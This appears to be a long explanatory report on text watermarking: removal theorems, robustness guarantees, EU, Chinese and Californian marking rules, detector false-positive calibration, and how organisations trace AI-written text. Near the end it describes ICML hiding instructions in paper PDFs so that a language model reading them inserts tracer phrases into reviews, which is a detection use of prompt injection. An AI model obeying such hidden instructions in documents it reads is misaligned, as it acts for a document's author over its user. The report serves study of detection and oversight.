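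These results show that the process in the proof is slow and often damages the text. They don't show that watermarks are hard to remove, because a text can keep its subject and plot while losing the statistical pattern in its words. That must have happened in the 26% of cases where the watermark disappeared, since every text could still be traced to its original. Making a text independent of its original is enough to remove a watermark, but the tests of ordinary paraphrase also showed that it isn't necessary.

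The human review was also small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination. Zhang and colleagues had reported only minor quality losses in their own experiments, but they relied on GPT-4 as the judge.

Another objection is that small changes may not connect all good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one change at a time. Both are good stories, but many versions in between would be incoherent, and a strict judge would reject them. The theorem could still apply if the remover can make larger changes or accept a temporary loss of quality, but the remover would then need a more capable tool.

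Factual and specialised work is harder to judge. A medical report with a changed dose may read well, and only someone who knows the right dose would reject it. For code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that no universal judge can exist, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it does what the prompt requires. Ordinary tests may still be enough for someone removing a watermark from one short program.

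Length adds to the difficulty. A change on page 3 of a long report can contradict a figure on page 40, so the judge has to check the whole document after each change. A longer text also needs more changes before it becomes independent of the original.

Removal becomes harder still if the text has to keep its original content. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) studies watermarks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. A rewriting model trained to evade detection did so for more than 97% of responses when it could drop much of their substance. When the rewrite had to score at least 4 out of 5 for keeping the substance, the success rate fell to between 26% and 38% in three sets of tests. When it had to score at least 4.5, the rates were 1%, 7% and 37%, no better than ordinary paraphrase by a language model. These figures don't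 contradict the theorem, which requires equal quality rather than the same content. But they matter to anyone who wants to pass on a particular analysis, because a different text of equal quality wouldn't contain it.

Stronger models probably make both assumptions more realistic. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so better models should be better at judging changes as well as making them. Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, which learn mostly from finished texts and rarely see drafts with corrections. However, they mostly tested judges from 2024, and they accept that later reasoning models could be accurate enough. Their 77% is therefore weak evidence about what a remover could do with a model from late 2026.

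### What researchers have proved possible

Weak watermarks can be guaranteed to survive a certain number of edits. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proves that each edit can lower the Unigram watermark's score by only a limited amount, because the same words are green at every position. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green and a 400-word text has 300 green words, which gives a z-score of 10. Replacing 50 words can remove at most 50 green ones, so the z-score can't fall below 5, whichever words someone picks. A long text with the same proportion of green words can keep its watermark even if almost a quarter of its words are replaced.

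Other guarantees use error-correcting codes. Christ and Gunn (*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, 2024) designed codes whose strings look random to anyone without the key. A model can use such a string in place of its usual random numbers. Its output then looks ordinary, but someone with the key can still recognize the string after some of it has changed. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, 2024) proved that the codes also withstand changes chosen by someone who has studied other coded strings. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) extends the approach to inserted and deleted words, up to a fixed share of the text.

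Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found the limit of this approach in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. If the hidden string consists of bits and someone changes each bit independently, no watermark can reliably survive changes to more than half of them. Replacing every bit with a coin toss changes half of them on average and leaves pure noise. With q possible symbols instead of two, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or 75% for four symbols. The researchers also constructed codes that survive any rate of changes below the limit, so the limit is exact in this setting.

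These percentages refer to the hidden string, not to the words a reader sees. A model can follow the string only where it has a choice of words, so predictable text contains mismatches with the string before anyone edits it. Editing can then quickly use up the remaining tolerance for mismatches.

A watermark can also depend on what an output shows or means. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) generate several complete images from the same prompt, then use a key to choose one by its content. They argue that someone who sees only the chosen image can't tell which details the prompt required and which the watermark selected, so they can't change the watermark's details without risking the prompt's. This protection is weaker if the person removing the watermark also wrote the prompt, as a student submitting generated work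 would have.

The method is also weak on single images. The chosen image is one of N ordinary samples, so the chance of flagging it is at most N times the false-positive rate. With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 32% of marked images when testing them one at a time. The evidence adds up over several images from one source, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' argument, and the AUROC rose from 0.920 for one image to 1.000 for ten.

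### Watermarks in open models

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the code that adds an ordinary watermark. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) therefore put the watermark in the model itself. For each token, they add a small random number to the setting in the last layer that makes that token more or less likely. The list of these numbers is the key. A detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text, and about 300 tokens can be enough to detect the watermark.

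Someone who had the original model could easily remove the watermark, because subtracting the original from the marked model would reveal the key. Without the original, the remover doesn't know which tokens the watermark made more likely and which it made less likely. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 such settings, and changing them all at random will almost certainly do very little to cancel the watermark. The remover has to make a much larger change, which damages the model's writing. In the proof, the change needed for removal is larger than the change that added the watermark by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the vocabulary size, or about 57 for 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants.

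The proof assumes that the remover's best guess at the original model is the marked model, with random uncertainty in every direction. For detection from text, it also assumes that the remover changes only settings in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that a remover who found a successful change elsewhere could use it to find one in the last layer, but they leave the formal proof to future work. The guarantee therefore doesn't directly cover further training that changes the whole model.

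In experiments on two OPT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, the strongest attack tested reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. These models are small and old by current standards. Work on modified open models continues, including in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026).

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

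The impossibility theorem and the guarantees make different assumptions about the remover.

| Result | What the remover may do | What limits the remover | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility theorem | Change a response any number of times | Each version must be as good as the original | The watermark can be removed |
| Guarantees against editing | Change a limited share of the words or hidden symbols | The size of the change | The watermark survives if the text is long and varied enough |
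| Watermarks in open models | Change the model's last-layer settings | Uncertainty about the original model | Removal causes a large loss of quality |

Suppose a watermark is guaranteed to survive changes to 20% of the words in an essay. A person who keeps rewriting until none of the original sentences remain has far exceeded that limit, so the guarantee no longer applies. The essay may still deserve the same grade, as the impossibility theorem requires.

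The result for open models assumes that the remover has limited knowledge of high-quality text. In the impossibility theorem, the remover can recognize writing as good as the marked model's. Christ and colleagues cite that theorem as a reason their own proof needs to limit the remover's knowledge.

Weak watermarks are still useful when people have little reason to remove them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI output out of training data, and to make cheating or misinformation less convenient. They don't expect any watermark to stop someone determined to remove it.

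### A model that never marked its output

All watermark guarantees assume a marked text or a marked model, so none applies to a person who uses a capable model that never added a watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that removal is a meaningful problem only if the remover's own tools are much weaker than the marked model, because otherwise the remover could ignore the marked answer and generate a new one with those tools. Christ and colleagues likewise have to exclude anyone who knows enough to train an unmarked model.

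Unwatermarked models are widely used. ChatGPT's answers ordinarily have no watermark outside the EU, and many people run open models on their own computers. If one of these models is good enough for the task, an unremovable watermark in every other model makes no difference. An investigator then has to rely on a post-hoc detector, which is subject to the TV limit, or on the provider's records if there are any. Watermarking future open models would help only with those models, because nobody can recall the unmarked copies already downloaded.

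## Which rules depend on tracing AI output?

The European Union, China and California have all passed laws that require AI companies to mark at least some of what their systems generate, but no known text watermark survives every rewrite. The EU's rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, prompted the recent text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT. It requires marks to be "robust", and a mark that disappears when someone paraphrases the text may not meet that requirement.

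### Who has to mark what

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible. What counts as feasible depends partly on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

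The duty to mark AI output falls on whoever provides the system, even under an open-source licence. The European Commission's (2026) July guidelines on Article 50 mention students who use AI to write their homework. Article 50 doesn't require them to disclose it, but the chatbot's provider still has to mark the text. A company that only publishes a model, without building a system around it, doesn't have to mark output, though the Commission encourages it to add marks that others can rely on. Organisations that use AI professionally have separate duties to label deepfakes and some published text.

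The marking rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, and systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime. Spelling and grammar correction count as standard editing, according to a European Commission press release (2026). Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation*, a guide from a company that sells AI translation, describes translated text as exempt under the final guidelines. If that reading is right, an essay by ChatGPT could lose its watermark in translation and get no new one, without the translation company breaking the rule.

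The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words, messages that only other machines read, and the intermediate reasoning of AI agents. A provider can therefore comply even if its watermark is almost undetectable in code. This contradicts Nemecek and colleagues, who wrote that code falls under the same duty as everything else. An investigator also can't expect to find marks in the messages that AI agents send each other.

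Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet the marking requirement under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page lists the enforcers, mainly national market surveillance authorities and, for systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office.

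The guidelines took longer to become official. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) made them applicable only after formal adoption in all languages. By early November, the Commission's website described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which marks to use or how much editing they have to survive. Six independent experts supplied some of the detail in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June. Signing is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission's (2026) list, updated on November 18, has 266.

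Only 103 of those signed the section on marking and detection, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The others signed only the section on labelling deepfakes and published text. xAI (the developer of Grok), the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the image generator Midjourney are on neither list of signatories. The European Commission says companies that don't sign have to show in another, equally adequate way that they comply.

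Signatories have to mark images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs with at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is required for texts longer than 200 tokens. Signatories may also keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs, as in retrieval detection, but can't rely on these alone.

Puccetti's study for the Commission explains why one method is rarely enough. It covers five ways of tracing text:

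- watermarks
- structural marking, which Puccetti suggests for models whose weights are public
- metadata
- logs of a provider's outputs
- post-hoc detectors

None of these marking methods meets all the Act's requirements. Marks that survive heavy editing make it easier for someone to alter a text and have the provider blamed for the result. Digital signatures and other marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove. Combining a watermark with signed metadata helps, but someone can still delete the metadata and then alter the watermarked text. No method works across companies unless they agree on how to check each other's marks. Plain text has the least protection under the Code, with only one mark, of the kind that rewording damages most.

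Signatories must also offer a free detector, which the public must be able to use if it may see the content. The exception is watermarks in plain text. As long as these remain less reliable, a company may restrict access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed record of the result, which could be useful in a dispute. A company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still recognizes older content.

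### What the Code requires for edited content

Bontcheva and colleagues begin with a general requirement that marks and detectors keep working as intended, as far as technically feasible, after both ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. Under the more detailed rules, signatories must ensure that their marks and detectors are robust to typical processing, including replacing words, paraphrasing, round-trip translation, cropping, taking screenshots, filming a screen, and playing and re-recording audio. For attacks such as removal and regeneration, signatories must instead choose plausible threats and assess how well their marks resist them.

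This distinction is hard to apply to text because a detector processes only the words, and a paraphrase has the same effect on a watermark whether the writer wanted to hide something or just disliked the style.

The Code's measure of resistance to attacks is also better suited to forgery than to removal. Signatories measure resistance by whether they can tell that someone has tampered with a mark, but a completely removed watermark leaves nothing to examine. They also have to report the same types of error rates as for unedited content, which would count the missing watermark as a failure. However, the Code doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

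Its rules against removal mostly concern metadata. Signatories must preserve, as far as they can, the metadata in files that users give their systems, and their terms or documentation must forbid users from deliberately removing it. They don't have to forbid paraphrasing that removes a watermark. Signatories also may not sell or promote tools meant to circumvent watermarks or metadata, but this ban doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed. For open-source systems, advice to users in the documentation is enough.

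If someone removes a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads the unmarked copy, the law firm Slaughter and May expects difficult questions about who is liable and how to divide liability among the companies and people involved.

### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 1, 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's rules.

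| | EU | China | California, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to mark content | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Online services that generate text, audio, images, video or virtual scenes | Providers of public systems with over a million monthly users, for images, audio and video only |
| Whether removal is forbidden | No general ban in Article 50, but Code signatories have to forbid deliberate removal of metadata | Yes, if malicious, and supplying tools for it is also forbidden | No general ban on users, but large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from 2027 |
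| How compliance could be checked | Providers' detectors, and test results that regulators can request | Visible labels, metadata in a standard format, and information that providers give regulators | A free public detector from each provider |

China relies less on marks that are hard to remove. Its rules require a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata, while watermarks are encouraged but optional. Anyone can delete a line of text or a metadata field in seconds, so the rules rely heavily on the ban on removing labels and on the platforms. A platform that finds no label but sees other signs of AI generation has to tell users that the content may be artificial. Compliance is easy to check on an unaltered file, but a paraphrased text copied into a new document may have no label.

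California requires hidden marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, again as far as technically feasible. The law does not cover text, which is the hardest case. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled it.

### Can a mark that a rewrite removes be "robust"?

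The European Commission's guidelines define robustness as the ability to identify AI content accurately under varying conditions, including common alterations and adversarial attacks. Current text watermarks would have trouble meeting that definition. In OpenAI's own test, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms hid most of the watermarks, and word replacement is one of the Code's examples of typical processing.

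But the law requires robustness only as far as it is technically feasible. Under the guidelines, a provider doesn't have to use a method that is still undeveloped or unavailable. The "state of the art" means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A regulator would probably regard Schäfer and colleagues' dual-embedding watermark as experimental, even though it survived translation better than SynthID-Text. Feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, although the law does take costs into account.

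There is a good case for judging a watermark's robustness against the best available alternative. If "robust" meant surviving any thorough paraphrase, probably no company could legally offer a text generator in the EU. A fragile watermark is still useful when people have no reason to remove it. Puccetti also warns that demanding more robust marks could make it easier to blame a provider for text that someone else has altered. The standard can rise over time, because providers have to adapt their methods as the technology improves.

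The opposing argument is that companies could comply with marks that are of little use. Nemecek and colleagues fear that watermarking will become a "compliance ritual", which companies perform because the law requires it while outsiders can't tell whether it works. The Code gives some grounds for this fear, because signatories may use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist, and it doesn't specify how many words a test should replace. OpenAI's watermark was detectable in 66% of texts after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, but in only 17% after 25% were replaced. A company could honestly report either figure as its watermark's resistance to word replacement.

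The definition of the state of the art is also somewhat circular, because accepted good practice depends heavily on what the largest companies do. If they all deploy similar watermarks that paraphrasing removes, regulators may accept those watermarks as the standard.

The best-available reading fits the wording of the Act better, so a watermark can probably comply even if rewriting the text removes it. But regulators can't tell whether a company has done what is feasible unless they can compare its watermark with others on similar texts, with the same edits and false-positive rate. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough comparison, but Anthropic has published none for edited text.

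### Five proposals for checking the marks

Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements that would let outsiders test what companies say about their watermarks. The Code already covers part of this.

| Proposed requirement | What it would help to check | What the Code requires now |
|---|---|---|
| Matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score | Writing quality, survival after editing, and how often human text edited by a model gets flagged | A detector, but no scores or matched outputs |
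| Disclosure of the watermark's configuration | How strong the watermark is and where it is switched off | Documents for regulators on request, but no public disclosure |
| Accredited audits | How a company manages its keys and calibrates its detector | Access for regulators on request, with independent testing optional |
| A shared test protocol | How companies, languages and types of content compare | Companies' own benchmarks until recognized ones exist |
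| Interoperable detection | Text that has passed through several companies' models | A working solution by February 2, 2027 |

A company could meet the first two requirements by itself. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the configuration shouldn't help people remove the watermark, because it reveals nothing about the key and the attacks known to work, such as paraphrasing, don't use it.

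Only an audit could show whether a company secretly gives each customer a different key, and there is currently no accredited body to carry one out. The researchers also want people to be able to dispute a detector's result without relying entirely on the company. If Claude's detector wrongly linked a journalist's article to Claude, the journalist could currently challenge the finding only through Anthropic's own tools.

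The Code specifies no shared detection interface, as Nemecek and colleagues write, but it does more for interoperability than they suggest, because it sets a deadline for making detectors work together. Companies can do this through a common way to query each other's detectors, a public marker in the content that shows which detector to use, a detector run by a group of companies, or something comparable. Puccetti suggests another version, in which a trusted authority checks a text for signed metadata and, if it finds none, sends the text to every participating company's detector. A fact-checker would then not have to apply to each company separately.

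The lack of a shared test is the more serious gap. The Act allows the European Commission to impose common rules if a code of practice proves inadequate, but the Commission has assessed this one as adequate. For now, there will be a common test only if the AI Office endorses one after consulting national representatives and a task force that includes the signatories. To make results comparable, the test would have to specify at least the length and type of text, the kind and amount of editing, and the false-positive rate. Nemecek and colleagues would also require separate results for each language.

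## What can oversight still do when origin can be erased?

Most rules about AI output eventually require somebody to interpret a detector's result. Rijo reports that the detection rate for OpenAI's text watermark is about 80% for unedited passages but only 17% for longer passages with a quarter of the words changed, both at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

Suppose half of 1,000 texts are machine-made. A detector with an 80% detection rate misses 100 of the 500 machine texts and correctly passes 495 of the 500 human ones. A text that tests negative therefore has a 100 in 595 chance of being machine-made, or 17%. If the detection rate falls to 17%, the detector misses 415 machine texts and the chance rises to 415 in 910, or 46%, only slightly below the 50% before the test.

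Now suppose only 5% of the texts are machine-made, as in the earlier example of a university checking 10,000 essays. When the detector caught 80% of the machine-made essays, a positive result was right 81% of the time. If it catches 17%, it correctly flags 85 essays but still wrongly flags 95, so a positive result is right only 47% of the time.

| Chance that a text is machine-made | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 17% |
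|---|---|---|
| Half of texts machine-made, positive result | 99% | 94% |
| Half of texts machine-made, negative result | 17% | 46% |
| 5% of texts machine-made, positive result | 81% | 47% |
| 5% of texts machine-made, negative result | 1% | 4% |

Erasure weakens negative results most. When it cuts the detection rate from 80% to 17% at a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds of machine origin by 17 instead of 80 (the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate). A negative result divides the odds by only about 1.2 (99/83) instead of about 5 (99/20), and a test with no value would divide them by 1.

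### Is the false-positive rate really 1%?

These calculations assume the 1% rate is correct, but *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the real rate can be much higher, for two reasons.

Many watermarks come with a mathematical limit on how often they wrongly flag human writing, but the limit holds only on average over all the keys a provider could have drawn. For example, the average is 1% if 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. A provider that draws one key and uses it for everything then has a one in ten chance of wrongly flagging 10% of human texts for as long as it keeps that key.

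Real keys differ because human texts have so much in common. In a green-list watermark that uses one preceding token, the word "the" determines the green list for a large share of English text. If a key happens to make many common nouns green after "the", nearly every English document scores a little too high.

Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and tested them on unwatermarked text from 11 collections. They counted a key as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection when the target false-positive rate was 1%. For the green-list watermark, between 6% and 15% of keys were bad, depending on the collection, although the average false-positive rate stayed below 1%. Their copy of OpenAI's textGrain did better, with no bad keys on Wikipedia or general web text and about 4% on computer code, which often repeats long passages such as licence notices.

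The textGrain copy uses four preceding tokens, so no single context recurs often enough to matter in ordinary prose. A provider that uses a longer context to protect innocent writers also makes its watermark easier to erase.

The second reason concerns calibration. Some detectors have no formula for how unmarked text should score, so the provider runs the detector on a sample of unmarked text and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the sample exceeds. That threshold works for the key in use, but only on text that resembles the sample. Dao and colleagues calibrated the trained detector for SynthID-Text on general web text and then tested it on other kinds of text.

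| Unwatermarked text | Average false-positive rate, target 1% |
|---|---|
| General web text | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% |
| Chat logs | 7.7% |
| Business emails | 10.7% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% |
| US court opinions | 20.8% |
| Python code | 34.1% |

On each of the last five collections, all 1,000 keys were bad. If 5% of a set of legal documents were machine-made and the detector caught 80% of those, a positive result would be right about 17% of the time instead of 81%. Calibration also went out of date. After calibration on web text from one year, this detector got worse on text from later years faster than any other.

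These results do not come from Google's or Anthropic's own detectors. Dao and colleagues infer that Google uses the trained version because the paper that introduced SynthID-Text concentrates on it. A company could also calibrate its detector on many kinds of text. A simpler detector for the same watermark, which averages the scores and uses a formula, stayed close to 1% on average in every collection. The results are a good reason to ask a provider what text it calibrated on before relying on a positive result in a disciplinary case.

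### A stricter threshold and its price

For watermarks with a formula, Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter threshold. If the target is α, the detector should flag a text only when the probability of getting its score by chance is at most α²/4. For a target of 1%, the threshold is 0.0025%.

At this threshold, the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is at most 0.0025%. If more than 0.5% of keys had a rate above 0.5%, those keys alone would push the average above 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, so at most 0.5% of keys can be that bad. The provider therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad key, and any other key flags at most 0.5% of human texts. These two risks add up to at most 1%. The proof doesn't rely on a sample of human writing, so new kinds of text can't undermine it in the same way. With this threshold, the researchers found no bad keys for any watermark they could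 apply it to.

The threshold rises from about 2.3 to 4.1 standard deviations above chance, so a typical marked text needs about three times as many words to reach it. For most watermarks, this lowers detection rates only slightly on 1,000-token passages. Detection stayed at 99.9% for the textGrain copy and fell from 97.8% to 93.4% for the simpler SynthID-Text detector. Rates would fall far more for short or edited texts. If scores vary as they do for unmarked text, the stricter threshold would cut OpenAI's detection rates for 400-token texts from 92% to roughly 37% before editing, from 66% to 9% after light editing, and from 17% to less than 1% after heavier editing.

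The correction doesn't work for a detector that depends on calibration. It would need at least 40,000 sample passages per key to report a probability that small, and even then the sample might not resemble the disputed text. A provider with any kind of watermark can also test its own key on large collections of human writing and replace the key if it flags too much of that writing.

### Checking a provider and measuring AI use

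A regulator can check whether a provider marks its output by requesting text from the provider's model and testing it before anyone edits it. If the detector finds the watermark in 80% of marked passages, about 80 of 100 requested passages should test positive, compared with about one false positive if the provider uses no watermark. A study for the European Commission (2026) judges marking techniques by their effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability, and only robustness directly concerns later editing. A regulator can test robustness too, by making the same edits to every provider's text.

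Measuring how much AI-generated text a large collection contains is harder, because the answer depends on how much people edited. If a detector flags a share f of the texts, the estimated share of machine-made texts is

(f − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a journal finds that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 9% of its submissions. If the detector catches 80% of machine text, about 10% of the submissions are machine-made. If authors edited the machine text so heavily that the detector catches only 17% of it, 50% of the submissions are machine-made.

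People also disagree about what to count as AI-generated. Pangram's makers estimated that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, warn that this figure may include reviews with only partial AI involvement. When they had models polish human-written reviews, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results "AI". At that rate, polishing could explain only about three of the 21 percentage points, even if every reviewer had done it. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes might explain more.

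Comparing two groups avoids some of this uncertainty. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, another large conference, which received 24,661 papers. One policy banned language models from reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. The organizers randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two. Pangram classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy. Even if neither percentage is accurate, the ban reduced AI use unless Pangram made different kinds of mistakes in the two groups.

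### Tracing outputs into another model

A company may train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. If those outputs carry a watermark, the new model may learn to favour the words that the watermark's key favours. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the original provider could detect this.

Researchers had a 14-billion-parameter "teacher" model write out its reasoning on 5,000 mathematics problems, once without a watermark and once each with the TextSeal, SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max watermarks. After filtering out wrong answers and other unsuitable examples, they trained a smaller "student" model on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 solutions from each set. They fed each solution to the student and recorded the token it assigned the highest probability at every position. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, they scored repeated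 sequences only once.

All three watermarks were clearly detectable in the students. For TextSeal, the probability of such a strong result by chance was about 4 in 10^110, equivalent to roughly 22 standard deviations. The test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens per watermark, so the average token contributed less than 2% of a standard deviation. At that strength, a passage of 400 tokens would score only about 0.3 standard deviations above chance, so the watermark is far too faint to identify a short text, even though it is easy to detect across a whole training set.

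To run the test, the provider needs the key, the solutions that the student learned from, and the student's prediction at every position. A competitor that offers only a chat window doesn't give access to those predictions. The students also learned from the teacher's exact wording, and rewording the solutions before training would presumably weaken the watermark, as it does in any other text. A positive result would show that a model had learned from watermarked outputs, but not who had collected them or whether they had permission.

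### Catching careless rule-breakers

To punish individuals, an organization needs convincing evidence about each text. ICML obtained such evidence by planting its own signal in the papers instead of relying on an AI company's watermark or a style detector. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the result.

In the method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, 2025), each paper's PDF contained an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person would not normally see it. The organizers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, the phrases usually appeared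 in the review.

The check found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. A person inspected every match, in case a reviewer had merely noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban.

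A general detector couldn't have justified this. NeurIPS, a similar conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.1% could lead to 75 wrongful accusations. At 3%, close to the rate for polished reviews, there could be 2,250. ICML's planted phrases were also evidence of the exact act the rule prohibited, so the organizers didn't have to decide how much of a review the machine had written.

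But the planted phrases missed most of the rule-breaking. They turned up in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey that excluded reviewers already caught, 22.5% of those who said they were under the ban admitted using a language model. In a sample of reviews for papers under the ban, Pangram classified only about half as human-written. These figures measure different things, since the survey counted people and included light polishing, which the planted phrases would often miss. Still, they all suggest that far more people broke the rule than ICML punished.

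Teachers can use the same approach for homework. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a version that puts the signal in the assignment, and warns that its absence from an answer doesn't prove the student worked alone.

### Incidents, determined actors and innocent people

An investigator often has a single text of unknown history, such as a threatening letter or a leaked report. Anthropic describes its watermark as a way of determining the likelihood that Claude was involved. A positive result is therefore a useful lead, because the investigator can then ask Anthropic for records.

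If one company's detector finds no watermark, another company's model may still have written the text. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *ByteMark* that even a shared watermarking method wouldn't solve this, because models divide text into tokens differently. The word "watermark" is one token for the model Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama, so a detector built for one model misreads text from another. They propose a watermark based on the bytes that computers use to store text, which are the same whichever model wrote it. One detector could then check text from every participating company, and a participating model that rewrote the text would mark it again. But all the companies would have to share a key, so a leak at any one of them could let outsiders imitate the mark.

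Someone who expects an investigation can use a model that doesn't mark its output, or reword the text thoroughly. The closer the detection rate gets to the false-positive rate, the less a positive or negative result changes the odds that a machine wrote the text. To identify such a person, investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the text, such as account records, messages or witnesses.

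This also hurts people under false suspicion. An honest writer and a careful cheat can both hand in a text with no watermark, so a negative result can't clear either of them. A second test may not help after a false positive. If the key happens to give high scores to phrases in a template that a lawyer reuses, the detector will probably flag the lawyer's next document too, and the two results together are hardly stronger evidence than one.

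Style detectors can have a similar problem. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, after the detector Pangram flagged a large part of their text. Saha and colleagues consider whether polishing alone could have caused this. If each section of a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, about two in a trillion 20-section papers would have more than half their sections flagged. But the errors may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper. The organizers also looked at authors' declarations of AI use and at submission patterns, which is safer than relying on the detector alone.

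### Are easily removed marks worth having?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks text watermarks have little future. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), he argues that even a weak model that adds no watermark of its own can reword a text well enough to remove an existing one. A public detector would let people check whether they had changed the text enough. He also doubts that companies can make their watermarks work together, as the AI Act asks, while keeping the secrecy that watermarks depend on.

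Most of the evidence on paraphrase agrees with the first point. The other points are weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their text detectors, so most people can't check whether their edits avoid detection, but this also prevents an innocent person from checking a text before handing it in. Only the key has to be secret; Google published the method behind SynthID-Text and still uses it.

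A watermark that is easy to remove can still identify machine-written text when people don't try to remove it. Anthropic's watermark is on by default and users can't turn it off, so removing it takes knowledge, time and a reason. Suppose 80% of the students who break a rule paste the model's answer unchanged, and the others reword it so well that the detector catches only 5% of them. A detector that catches 80% of unchanged answers would still find 65% of all the rule-breakers.

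ICML's experience supports this reply. Agarwal and colleagues say that the hidden instructions weren't difficult to get around and were public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Hundreds of reviewers still pasted in the phrases, even though they were experts in machine learning and many had their own papers at stake.

But one conference can't show how long this will last. Some reviewers told Kim and colleagues that the method was already obsolete, because people and newer models could avoid it. Removing a watermark now takes a little effort, but it could take none if popular writing software began to reword text automatically. Relying on defaults also misses the few people with the strongest reasons to hide what they did, and in a fraud or security case they may be the only ones who matter. Goedecke is right about them, but most rule-breaking in schools, offices and conferences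 is probably less careful.

### Other ways to hold people to account

An overseer can also rely on evidence that rewriting doesn't destroy, or make rules that don't depend on origin. Each option puts the burden on different people.

| Option | What it needs | Who carries the burden | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Companies that store outputs and let someone search them | Providers, and users whose private text stays on file | Models whose operators keep no logs |
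| Authenticated human originals | Cameras, recorders or editing software that sign files | Honest creators, who need the right equipment | A signed photo of a screen, or a person typing out a machine's text |
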